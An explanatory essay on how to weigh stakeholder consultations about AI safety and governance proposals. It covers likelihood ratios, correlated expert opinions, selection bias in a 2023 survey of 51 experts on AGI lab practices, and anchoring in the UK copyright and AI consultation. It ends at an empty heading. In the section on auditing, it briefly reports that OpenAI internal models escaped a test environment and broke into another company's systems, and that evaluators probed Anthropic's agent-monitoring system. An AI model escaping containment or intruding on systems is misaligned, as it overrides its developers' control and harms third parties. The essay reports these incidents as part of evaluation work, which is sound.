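# What stakeholder consultations can and cannot show about AI safety proposals

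## Kinds of consultation and how to weigh their results

A stakeholder consultation is any organised process in which experts or people affected by a proposal give their opinion of it before anyone adopts it. Governments have long consulted on matters such as taxes and environmental rules, and have recently begun to consult on artificial intelligence (AI). Universities, companies and research institutes also run consultations, usually as surveys or workshops.

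AI safety proposals depend on consultation more than most policy proposals do. A transport ministry that wants a lower speed limit can study towns that already have one, but a ministry that wants AI developers to let outsiders test a model before release has few earlier cases to study, so it asks people instead. Advocates then tend to quote the answers as percentages, such as the share of experts who support the measure. That figure can be good evidence for one conclusion and nearly worthless for another, depending on who answered and what they could know.

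### Five forms

In a one-off expert survey, the organisers send a questionnaire once to people they consider knowledgeable. Respondents see a list of statements or options, usually with a fixed scale, and never see each other's answers. The results are percentages, sometimes with written remarks. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 AI practitioners about whom their firms consult and why. They recruited 99 of them through Prolific, a platform of paid research participants, and the rest through their own online networks. Many surveys collect more opinion than experience, but this one collected more experience because each person answered mostly about one system they had worked on.

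A workshop brings a small group together to discuss a proposal. The participants hear the organisers' presentation first and then one another, and the discussion produces notes, a list of problems or perhaps a ranking. For *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), eight staff of one company (three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner) met for 90 minutes in November 2025. The first author explained the European Union's AI Act and introduced 14 requirements that the researchers had already identified. A group like that can say a great deal about how to meet the listed requirements, but it has less occasion to point out any that are missing.

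A Delphi panel is a survey in several rounds in which anonymous experts see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. It yields ratings, rankings and the arguments behind them. The panel in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) had 29 European AI experts and two rounds in mid-2024. The organisers had tested their questions at a Brussels roundtable the previous October, and they used the first round to find the issues the experts disagreed on most. Few respondents came from industry, which the researchers say limits some of the answers.

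In a written public comment process, an authority publishes a draft or a list of questions, and anyone may respond before a deadline. United States agencies must do this for most new regulations and must consider the comments they receive. The comments vary widely in length, and officials sometimes publish a reply. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three such consultations on AI policy. The United States received 326 comments, 74% of them from individuals. Australia received 510. Colombia received 73, mostly from academics, in a window of just over a week. Its science ministry had released the draft two days before the window opened, and at least one respondent had trouble finding it.

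Drafting with stakeholders goes furthest, because outsiders help to write the proposal. Practitioners of public participation often use the IAP2 spectrum, a scale that runs from informing people through consulting, involving and collaborating to empowering them. Joint drafting sits at "collaborate", where the authority develops the alternatives together with the public. Aaronson and Moreno found that none of the three governments they studied got as far as "involve". *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a city-level study, comes closer. City staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups spent three stages getting to know a public register of the city's algorithms and one of the systems in use, before mapping together how the city governs such systems. Joint drafting produces a shared text or diagram, and people outside the process will find it hard to work out afterwards who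 agreed with which part.

### What the respondents can know

Asking whether a proposal is good means asking at least six questions, and people who can answer one often cannot answer another.

| Question | Meaning | Who knows at first hand |
|---|---|---|
| Is it clear? | Do readers understand what it requires? | Every reader |
| Is it acceptable? | Are the people who must carry it out or live with it willing to? | Those people, each for themselves |
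| Is it feasible? | Do the available technology, money, staff and law allow it? | People who do the work now |
| Is it efficacious? | How much does it reduce harm when people carry it out fully and well? | Nobody, until someone has tried it |
| Is it effective? | How much does it reduce harm as actually adopted, obeyed and enforced? | Nobody, until it is in force |
| Is it legitimate? | Have the affected people had a fair say in the decision? | Those people, about their own treatment |

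Respondents can hardly be wrong about whether a proposal is clear to them, since their confusion shows that it isn't. The American request for comments that Aaronson and Moreno studied contained 9 major questions with 52 sub-questions, and they report that some respondents seemed confused by the specifics and the number of questions. Respondents also know what they would accept, though they may exaggerate their reluctance if they expect to bargain. Their knowledge of what is feasible is less even. An engineer knows how her own company prepares a model for release but may know nothing about a competitor's process or a regulator's budget.

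Efficacy and effectiveness are different in kind. An expert may have excellent reasons, drawn from aviation or laboratory experiments on models, for thinking that outside testing would prevent accidents, but her answer is still a forecast. A judgement of effectiveness also includes a guess about how firms and inspectors will behave.

Respondents also tend to write about the part of a proposal that affects them. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on the rules of 44 US agencies and used language models to sort the claims by main concern. Economic cost was the main concern in 63% of industry claims, and legal authority in 67% of claims from law firms. Safety was the most common concern in claims from labour unions, at 39%, while individuals' claims were spread across many concerns. A pooled count of "for" and "against" therefore depends heavily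 on the mix of respondents.

The people closest to the work do not necessarily bring the most evidence about results. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, and comments from civil society organisations contained 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. These findings are consistent with companies describing their own operations, which would make their comments most useful on feasibility, but they are equally consistent with companies making unsupported claims.

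### How far an answer should move a belief

Since no respondent has seen an untried proposal work, an endorsement is indirect evidence, and a standard rule of probability gives its weight:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Prior odds are the odds a person gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

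Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official thinks a proposed safety measure has a 30% chance of working, and a survey then finds that experts strongly endorse it. If experts strongly endorse such measures with probability 0.9 when they work and 0.6 when they don't, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The official's prior odds are about 0.43, so the posterior odds are 0.43 × 1.5, or about 0.64, which is a probability of about 39%.

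Suppose 30 of 100 proposals work, and experts endorse 27 of those 30 and 42 of the 70 that do not. Then 27 of the 69 endorsed proposals, or 39%, work.

Strong endorsement therefore raises the official's estimate by only nine points, from 30% to about 39%, because experts have a 0.6 probability of strongly endorsing even a useless measure. They may endorse it because it sounds responsible, because it requires nothing of them, or because they want somebody to do something. If they endorsed only one useless measure in ten, the likelihood ratio would be 9 and the estimate would rise to about 79%. With the original figures, the official would have learned more from lukewarm answers, since the absence of strong endorsement has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 and lowers the estimate from 30% to about 10%.

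Spangher and colleagues had language models write comments on 558 actual US rule proposals. Outright opposition made up about 5% of the models' claims, compared with 30% of the human commenters' claims. Approval from a source that almost never disapproves is weak evidence (its likelihood ratio is close to 1), however fluent the comment.

A specific objection can be far stronger evidence. Suppose, in another invented example, that the proposal requires an outside auditor to test the final version of a model for two weeks before release. An engineer who manages releases writes that her team keeps adjusting the model until two days before launch, so the auditor would be testing a version that nobody ever uses. Officials check with two other companies and find the same schedule. If the rule would work as written, the probability that such an objection would turn up and survive checking might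 be 0.02. If the rule would not work, it might be 0.3. The evidence is fifteen times as probable if the rule would not work, so the official's probability that it would work falls from 30% to just under 3%.

The letter is useful evidence mainly because the engineer has watched the process that the rule would govern and describes something others can verify. If nobody could check her account, the ratio would be close to 1, because a company that dislikes the rule might send a similar letter in either case. If the probabilities of such a letter were 0.25 and 0.3, the estimate would fall only from 30% to about 26%. The objection also applies only to the current draft. An official who moves the audit, or bars changes after it, has a new proposal and should make a new estimate.

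American regulators do seem to use detailed comments. Spangher and colleagues judged that about 30% of comments in their collection showed specialised knowledge. Of the comments they matched to a provision the agency had modified, about 11% had wording that went directly into the final rule, compared with 26% of those matched to a newly added provision. Language models did the matching and labelling, and human reviewers confirmed 80% of a sample of the direct-uptake labels. Tran and colleagues cite a less encouraging analysis of 854 federal rules, in which roughly two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. These figures show that officials found something in the comments worth borrowing or answering, but they don't measure whether the altered rules worked better.

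### Why the number of respondents misleads

Large comment totals impress people, but they are sometimes wrong. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov, the US government's comment site, could declare that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that figure to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on one proposal, where the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true number was just over 164,000. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the rulemaking statute does not require agencies to consider how many comments arrive. Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments on AI and kept 2,664 after removing very short ones,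 mass-campaign duplicates and unusable files.

An honest count misleads too, for a mathematical reason. Treat each opinion as the truth plus an error. Let v be the variance of one person's error and r the correlation between the errors of any two people. The average of n opinions then has an error variance of v(1 + (n−1)r)/n. If the errors were independent, m opinions would have an error variance of v/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent opinions, by a derivation that also appears in *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026):

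m = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

As n grows, m approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Opinions collected | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 51 | 51 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Ceiling | none | 10 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

At r = 0.3, 51 people count as about 3.2 independent opinions and 1,000 people as about 3.3. Suppose that one expert's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying 51 such endorsements together as if they were independent gives an absurd ratio of nearly a billion. Counting them as 3.2 opinions gives a ratio of about 3.7, which by this rough calculation would raise the official's confidence from 30% to about 61%.

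Some expert panels have shown correlations of 0.3 or more. *Expert Aggregation with Dependence* (Kallen and Cooke, 2002) examined panels that had answered questions with known answers. It recorded whether each expert's estimate fell above or below the truth and correlated the results between experts. The average correlation was about 0.55 for eight experts in a nuclear-safety study and 0.32 for five investment managers forecasting office rents. But the paper could reject independence in only about half of its panels. The other panels tended to have few test questions, so the test may have lacked the power to detect a connection. *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) later analysed the whole Delft database from which these panels came. In studies where experts' judgements were correlated, forecasting models that allowed for the correlation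 did better.

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) derives a model in which the correlation between judges depends on five underlying parameters. AI policy specialists read many of the same papers and go to the same meetings, so a fairly high correlation between their judgements would not be surprising, though nobody can measure it properly until there are outcomes to compare those judgements with.

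AI systems that grade other systems' answers offer a cleaner test, because researchers have a reference answer for every item. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families as judges on 1,000 reasoning items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

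The formula assumes that every pair of opinions is equally correlated, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns against treating the ceiling as a general bound where correlations have some other structure. The formula also describes averages. *The Phases of Hierarchy* works through a case in which everyone copies a single voice some of the time and judges independently otherwise. In that case, enlarging the group keeps improving the majority verdict on the independent occasions, whatever the ceiling on the average. Where opinions fall into separate clusters, *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) shows that error tends to fall as the number of clusters rises. An organiser therefore gains almost nothing from a fifty-second expert from the same circle, but may gain a good deal from the first safety inspector or the first critic from outside the field.

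A bias that everyone shares is worse than correlated errors, because extra respondents do not reduce it at all. If every opinion is biased by the same amount b, the expected squared error of the average is b² + v(1 + (n−1)r)/n, where n is the number of respondents, v is the variance of each opinion and r is the correlation between any two. Adding respondents shrinks the second term toward vr but leaves b² unchanged.

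A large survey can make a wrong answer look precise if its sample is unrepresentative. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared surveys from spring 2021 with official vaccination counts. A survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, was 17 percentage points too high by May, according to Bradley's summary in *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021). A Census Bureau survey of about 75,000 people was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos poll of 1,000 people, whose organisers had worked to make the sample representative and even gave tablets to people without internet access, came close to the official numbers. The researchers calculated that the Facebook survey's 250,000 responses had an effective sample size below 10 in April, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim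 to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021).

Answers about vaccination could at least be compared with an official count. No such count exists for an untried AI rule, so if experts share a mistaken assumption about it, their answers will not reveal the mistake.

### Reasons to consult anyway

Consultation is still worthwhile, since predicting effects is only one of its uses and probably the one it serves worst. People who must live under a rule deserve a hearing whether or not they can predict its effects. A fair procedure also gives the losing side a reason to accept the decision. Kallina and colleagues reviewed 56 guidance documents on responsible AI from 29 organisations for their reasons for involving stakeholders. These included rebalancing decision power and understanding a system's social setting (26 organisations each), anticipating risks better (22), public understanding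 and trust (16), and public scrutiny (15). One of the documents, from the research institute Data & Society, argues that "people trust processes they understand and influence."

The number of respondents matters more when the question is how many people accept a measure. A thousand respondents can give a good estimate if they resemble the population. But an open call for comments seldom produces such a group, and even a good sample can only show what people want.

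Holding a consultation does not by itself make a decision legitimate. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) ties legitimacy to how organisers use people's contributions and whether they keep their commitments. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places one-off consultations and user surveys on the middle rungs of Arnstein's ladder, a ranking of forms of citizen participation. On these rungs, people give feedback but have no power to decide. On this view, consultation may be necessary but still insufficient if the organisers keep control of the agenda and the criteria.

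Outsiders can check some of this. Colombia's ministry published its final AI roadmap six days after comments closed. Aaronson and Moreno found that it kept the draft's structure and content and marked no changes as coming from the public. Australia's government took over five months to publish a response, which linked concerns to measures, including a temporary expert group to design safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno judged none of the three governments responsive by their demanding standard, but readers of the Australian document can at least see what officials heard and what they did about it.

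Finding errors in a draft is the most modest use of a consultation and the easiest to defend. It doesn't require a representative sample or independent opinions, because one correct comment is enough. If a commenter points out that two clauses set different deadlines for the same report, an official can check the draft.

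## Who answers: the 2023 survey of 51 experts on AGI lab practices

A correct comment can improve a draft no matter who sends it, but a percentage describes a group, so readers need to know how that group was formed. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do to reduce its risks. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and their "AGI labs" included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Their headline finding was that 98% of respondents agreed with each of five practices, including risk assessments before release and third-party audits.

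### The questions and the answers

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI emailed 92 people and received 51 replies (55.4%) between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents rated 30 compulsory statements and up to 20 optional ones about what labs should do, from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2). They could also choose "I don't know", which the averages leave out. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, which allows 13 to 22 seconds a statement, depending on how many optional ones they answered.

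These are the five statements with the highest average agreement and the five with the lowest:

| Labs should... | Answers | Agreed | Disagreed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| assess risks before deployment | 51 | 50 (98%) | 0 | 1.90 |
| test models for dangerous capabilities | 51 | 50 (98%) | 0 | 1.88 |
| commission third-party model audits | 51 | 50 (98%) | 1 | 1.80 |
| restrict the use of powerful models | 51 | 50 (98%) | 0 | 1.80 |
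| commission external red teams (outsiders who attack a model to find flaws) | 51 | 50 (98%) | 1 | 1.76 |
| notify a state body before deployment | 51 | 37 (73%) | 5 | 0.90 |
| notify parties the model will harm | 36 | 20 (56%) | 2 | 0.89 |
| let other labs scrutinise models | 39 | 23 (59%) | 6 | 0.72 |
| avoid sudden jumps in capability | 37 | 21 (57%) | 6 | 0.64 |
| notify other labs before deployment | 38 | 16 (42%) | 5 | 0.44 |

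Two more statements reached 98% agreement: that labs should monitor how people use their systems, and that they should review research for potential harms before publishing it. Across all 50 statements, an average of 85.2% of respondents agreed and 4.6% disagreed, and only the last statement in the table lacked majority agreement. The 98% applies to each practice separately, so as few as 46 of the 51 respondents (90%) may have agreed with all five, if a different person did not agree each time.

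Twenty-five respondents worked at AGI labs, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society, meaning think tanks and nonprofits. Three worked elsewhere, three declined to answer, and nobody chose government. People could pick more than one sector, so the paper's figure of 43.9% for lab staff is a share of 57 answers. Lab staff made up 49% of the 51 respondents.

Schuett and colleagues report that lab staff agreed more on average (1.54) than academics (1.16) or people in civil society (1.36). That finding looks doubtful, because a simple average of the per-statement means in their appendix comes to about 1.42 for lab staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society. The sectors differed more on some individual statements, though none of these differences was statistically significant in groups this small. Lab staff agreed less than other respondents with pausing development when a model shows sufficiently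 dangerous capabilities (1.36 against 1.91), and less than academics with notifying a state body before deployment (0.55 against 1.45). They agreed much more than everyone else with letting rival labs scrutinise their models (1.22 against 0.25).

The authors think they probably missed some leading experts and favoured people they knew, and that those who replied may differ from those who didn't. They suggest that later surveys include safety engineers, people from aviation and nuclear power, and more junior researchers. They did not ask respondents for their reasons or specify whether "should" meant now or in five years. Respondents named 50 more practices when asked which were missing.

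### Three filters

Selection bias is error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ from the people whose judgement the organisers want. Each of the 51 experts had to pass three filters to be included.

The choice of whom to invite probably pushed agreement up. The researchers chose sectors, then organisations, then individuals, and added some experts from outside those organisations. They judged expertise mainly by publications and job roles, and someone who has published on AGI governance has usually already decided that AGI needs governing. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, eleven worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and one at the researchers' own institute. None listed OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta, though some of the 18 unnamed respondents may have worked there.

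People who find the idea of an "AGI lab" silly, or who suspect that the survey mostly helps the companies, have little reason to spend 11 minutes on it. Their absence would also push agreement up. The direction of this bias is less certain, though, because a lab employee who agreed with everything may have stayed silent out of caution, and an annoyed critic may have answered at once. Invitees received reminders, and the request was repeated at an online workshop for them on 5 May, which 21 people attended. Reminders are good practice, but the workshop may have let some people hear their colleagues' views before they filled in the form.

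The third filter is that some people leave the field during the years it takes to build up the publications or job title that earns an invitation. People who decide that the danger is exaggerated tend to go and work on something else. So do some who conclude that no internal policy will make these companies safe, and who might have dismissed an audit that the lab itself commissions. Losing either group would probably raise agreement with a list of sensible precautions. The survey has no data on people who left the field, so the size of this effect is a guess.

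These filters also leave a group whose members think alike, so 51 answers amount to far fewer independent opinions.

### How much the missing answers could matter

The possible effect of non-response has exact limits. Suppose N people were invited, n answered a statement and a agreed with it. Agreement among everyone invited would then be a/N if none of those who didn't answer would have agreed, and (a + N − n)/N if all of them would have.

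| Labs should... | Answered | Agreed | Lowest possible agreement among the 92 | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| commission third-party model audits | 51 | 50 | 50/92 = 54% | 91/92 = 99% |
| have a plan for security incidents | 39 | 38 | 38/92 = 41% | 91/92 = 99% |
| notify other labs before deployment | 38 | 16 | 16/92 = 17% | 70/92 = 76% |

The distance between the two limits is the share of invitees who gave no answer, so it depends on how many people answered each statement. Agreement looks almost identical for audits (98%) and security incident plans (97%), but the statement on incident plans was optional and 12 of the 51 respondents skipped it, so its lower limit is 13 points below the one for audits.

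It is unlikely that all or none of the 41 people who did not reply would have agreed on audits. Agreement among the 92 people on the list would fall below 75% only if fewer than 19 of those 41 agreed, and 50 of the 51 who replied did. It is reasonable to believe that a large majority of the people on the list favoured audits in some form.

The calculation applies only to the people on the list. If 1,000 people in the world had relevant expertise (an invented number), the 50 known supporters would show only that at least 5% of them agreed. Schuett and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals around their averages, but these don't help either, because they measure chance error in random samples and the team picked its invitees deliberately.

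### What the 98% agreed to

The audit statement reads in full: "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." It does not specify who counts as a third party, what the auditor may see, who pays, whether anyone publishes the findings, or what happens if the model fails. The statement on risk assessment calls for "extensive measures" without naming any.

General wording raises agreement because people can accept a general statement if they like any one version of it. Suppose there are five ways to run an audit, and each of 100 experts would accept only one, with 20 experts favouring each. All 100 could agree that labs should commission audits, but 80 would oppose whichever design a regulator picked.

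The survey's answers fit this account. Nobody disagreed that labs should assess risks before deploying a powerful model. Another statement was that labs should treat significant updates like new models and, in particular, repeat that assessment. Seven of the 51 disagreed, and agreement fell to 80%. Of 36 respondents, 28 (78%) agreed with a similar statement about models that a lab uses only internally. The practice was the same in all three statements, but the last two specified when labs would have to do it and made the burden visible.

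Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their abstract framing probably raised agreement, and call that "a feature, not a bug", since broad support shows where detailed work is worth doing. They also suspect that vagueness sometimes lowered agreement. Statements on releasing models in stages, or only through an online interface, received less support, perhaps because the right release strategy depends on the circumstances.

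*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2023 survey, describes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. A respondent in 2023 could have taken "audit" to mean any of the four. Attendees at the May 2023 workshop had already named the lack of criteria for model audits as an obstacle to agreeing on best practices.

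### A survey with more specific questions

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked about thresholds, set in advance, above which an AI system needs extra safeguards. The team came from Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 experts, mostly from the OECD's own network, and 166 (43.8%) took part. Among those who gave a sector, academia, the public sector, the private sector and civil society each made up between a fifth and just over a quarter. The survey had 98 statements, rated on the same scale from −2 to 2.

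Broad principles again scored well. Respondents agreed that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold (1.56) and that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47), a word the paper acknowledges can be read in two ways. They also agreed that some level of risk should count as unacceptable (1.25).

Respondents agreed less with statements about how to design thresholds. The statement that some thresholds should depend on training compute, the amount of computation used to build a model, averaged 0.28. Respondents leaned against a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67), were neutral on two tiers (0.02) and gave limited support to more than two (0.50). The statement that crossing a risk threshold should not trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment, because risk estimates are unreliable averaged 0.00. The experts wanted a line for unacceptable risk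 but had no collective view on whether crossing it should stop a release.

Private-sector respondents also differed from the others on some points. They averaged −0.17 on using compute thresholds to pick out systems for closer scrutiny, while the others averaged 0.79. On notifying an independent public body when a system crosses a capability threshold, they averaged 0.50 and the others 1.33.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues ran a public consultation alongside the survey, with six open questions and 45 participants. Twenty-five participants called training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 wanted compute thresholds used only in combination with other kinds of threshold. Some questioned whether thresholds suit AI at all. The survey had not asked about that directly, and the researchers concede that it may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

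The two surveys differ in topic, date and respondents, so wording can't explain all of the difference in their results. Some of the 2025 statements were also mutually exclusive, such as those proposing one tier, two tiers and more than two, whereas respondents in 2023 never had to choose between practices. The later survey also had missing answers. About 113 of the 379 people invited (30%) were still answering by the final question, so the lowest and highest possible levels of agreement among all 379 would be some 70 percentage points apart.

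### In defence of the 51

The 2023 survey used a purposive sample, meaning that respondents were chosen for what they know. This is normal in research that seeks expert judgement, so the lack of a random sample is not a reason to dismiss the survey. A random sample of AI researchers would include many who had never thought about how a lab should govern itself. Even among the chosen respondents, a quarter answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, the standard term for managing risk across a whole company. The authors also argue that the field was small enough for the 92 people invited to include a large share of its leading experts.

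Respondents also judged the statements individually rather than simply agreeing with all of them. Support ranged from 98% to 42%, and the least supported statements are ones people could seriously object to, such as the statement that competitors should warn each other about releases.

The strongest reason to take the figure seriously is that support was similar across sectors. Lab staff gave third-party audits an average of 1.80, and academics and civil society gave them 1.82. An audit takes up a lab's time and may embarrass it, so its employees' support is more telling than support from people who face neither burden. They answered as individuals, not for their companies, but a lab that refuses any audit now has to explain why it rejects something that nearly every expert who replied, including lab staff, endorsed. These answers are good evidence of a norm, but respondents were not asked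 whether audits reduce harm.

### What the labs did next

The record since the survey is fairly clear for two of the five practices. The main source is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026 and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit. Two of its seven graders, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, are also named respondents to the 2023 survey, so the grades are not a wholly independent check, but the index also sets out what each company has published.

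Testing for dangerous capabilities is now routine at the leading companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta publish detailed results for their main models, on subjects such as cyberattacks and automated AI research. xAI's tests are narrower, and the Future of Life Institute found little or nothing from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. Even among the leaders, OpenAI and Meta reported no manipulation tests for the models in the index, although the 2023 statement gave the ability to manipulate people as an example of a dangerous capability.

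Whether labs have adopted third-party audits depends on what counts as an audit. The same four leading companies let outside organisations test models before release. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, testers had at most two to three weeks of continuous access, and OpenAI's external tests finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. The Future of Life Institute also looked for independent experts reviewing a company's own safety evaluations, which is closer to financial auditing, and found no mention of any at the nine companies.

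Some auditors have since gained more access to AI labs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases involving METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several unknown weaknesses. In July and August METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The evaluators could not query the model involved. The chief executives of both labs have since promised evaluators this kind of access, and an Illinois law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

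The survey explains little of labs' later adoption of these practices, because Schuett and colleagues drew many of their statements from things labs were already doing or planning. For example, OpenAI had commissioned outside tests of GPT-4's capabilities before releasing it in 2023 and had announced that it would commission audits. Choosing statements this way makes agreement more likely and makes later adoption look like a successful prediction.

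In 2023, 47 of the 51 respondents (92%) agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute reported that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had cited what their competitors might do. Attendees at the 2023 workshop had warned that a lab might give up profit for safety only if its rivals did the same.

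## How the question is put: the UK consultation on copyright and AI

Even well-chosen respondents can give misleading answers if the wording of the question favours one answer. Organisers seldom say which answer they hope for, so readers can rarely compare that hope with the replies. The UK government's consultation on copyright and AI, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, is a useful case because the document stated the government's preferred option beside the alternatives. It concerned whether companies may copy books, music and images to train AI models without permission, which makes it a governance proposal rather than a safety one.

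### Four options and a favourite

In the UK, a company that copies protected works to train a model needs a licence unless an exception applies. The existing exception for data mining, which means analysing large amounts of material automatically, covers only non-commercial research. The government listed four options in its consultation. Its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress under Section 137* (2025) gives the share of online respondents who supported each option, and its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds the emailed replies.

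| Option | Change to the law | Online replies | Online and email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 7% | 10% |
| 1 | Developers need a licence in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2 | Developers may copy works they can lawfully access, and creators cannot opt out | 0.5% | very few |
| 3 (preferred) | Developers may copy such works unless the right holder opts out, and must be more open about what they use | 3% | 3% |

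The UK government made its preference clear. In the foreword to the consultation paper, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), ministers wrote that "this status quo cannot continue" and promised to use the replies "to shape how we implement our proposed approach", as if they had already chosen the approach. The online form, the Intellectual Property Office's *Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, first asked people whether they agreed that option 3 was most likely to meet the government's objectives, and then let them name the option they preferred. A later page had the heading "Our proposed approach".

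The government received 11,520 replies, 10,110 of them through the online form, and about 80 officials read them without using AI. Most came from creators and the creative industries, who strongly opposed option 3. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured option 3 or option 2. More than 3,000 replies, just under a third, followed templates that campaigning organisations had circulated, but these do not explain the high support for option 1. Even if every template reply had come through the online form and backed option 1, more than 80% of the remaining online replies would still have backed it.

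In March 2026 the government wrote that option 3 was no longer its preferred way forward. Technology secretary Liz Kendall said it "no longer has a preferred option", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). The government also rejected option 2 for the time being and left the law unchanged. The law firm Simmons & Simmons noted in *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) that after five years of consultation the government had backed none of the four options.

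Besides the replies, the government's reasons included gaps in the evidence and rapid change in the AI sector and in other countries' laws. The accompanying impact assessment, also titled *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives only an illustration of the likely costs and benefits. The government had agreed to publish both documents as a compromise after the two Houses of Parliament fought over the subject during the passage of a data bill.

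### Anchoring

Anchoring is the pull of a first number, draft or option on later judgements. In 1995 Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, worked out how to measure it. They gave 156 psychology students at Berkeley a list of 15 quantities to estimate. One group, the calibration group, simply estimated them. The other two groups first had to say whether each quantity was more or less than a given number, the anchor, and then made their own estimates. The researchers took the anchors from the calibration group's answers, at the 15th percentile for the low anchor and the 85th for the high one. The size of the effect is the anchoring index:

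anchoring index = (median answer of high-anchor group − median answer of low-anchor group) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the two groups' answers were as far apart as the anchors.

One question was about the length of the Mississippi River. The low anchor was 70 miles and the high anchor 2,000. The median answers were 300 and 1,500 miles, so the index was (1,500 − 300) / (2,000 − 70), or about 0.62. The calibration group's median was 800 miles and the river is about 2,300 miles long, so the high anchor brought people closer to the truth. An anchor can help or harm depending on where it is relative to the true answer, which nobody knows for an untried rule.

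The effect held up in 2014, when the Many Labs project, an international team of psychologists, put four such questions to about 5,000 people. This time they told people a true limit, such as that Chicago has more than 200,000 inhabitants or that it has fewer than 5 million. Calculated with averages instead of medians, the index is about 0.47 for the number of babies born each day in the United States and 0.25 for the distance from San Francisco to New York. Few people have any idea how many babies are born each day, while many have some idea of the distance.

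The evidence is mixed for numbers that obviously have nothing to do with the question. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) found that students whose social security numbers ended in a higher two-digit number would pay more for wine or a keyboard. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) and Ioannidis and Offerman (2020) used dice instead and found no such effect.

A government's draft is more like the limits in the Many Labs questions than like a roll of the dice, because readers may reasonably assume that officials had grounds for it. Moving some way towards it can therefore be sensible. But if respondents agree partly because they trust the government's judgement, their agreement partly reflects that judgement and adds less support than a count of the replies suggests. They might have agreed almost as readily with a worse proposal, in which case the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

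### The order of the votes

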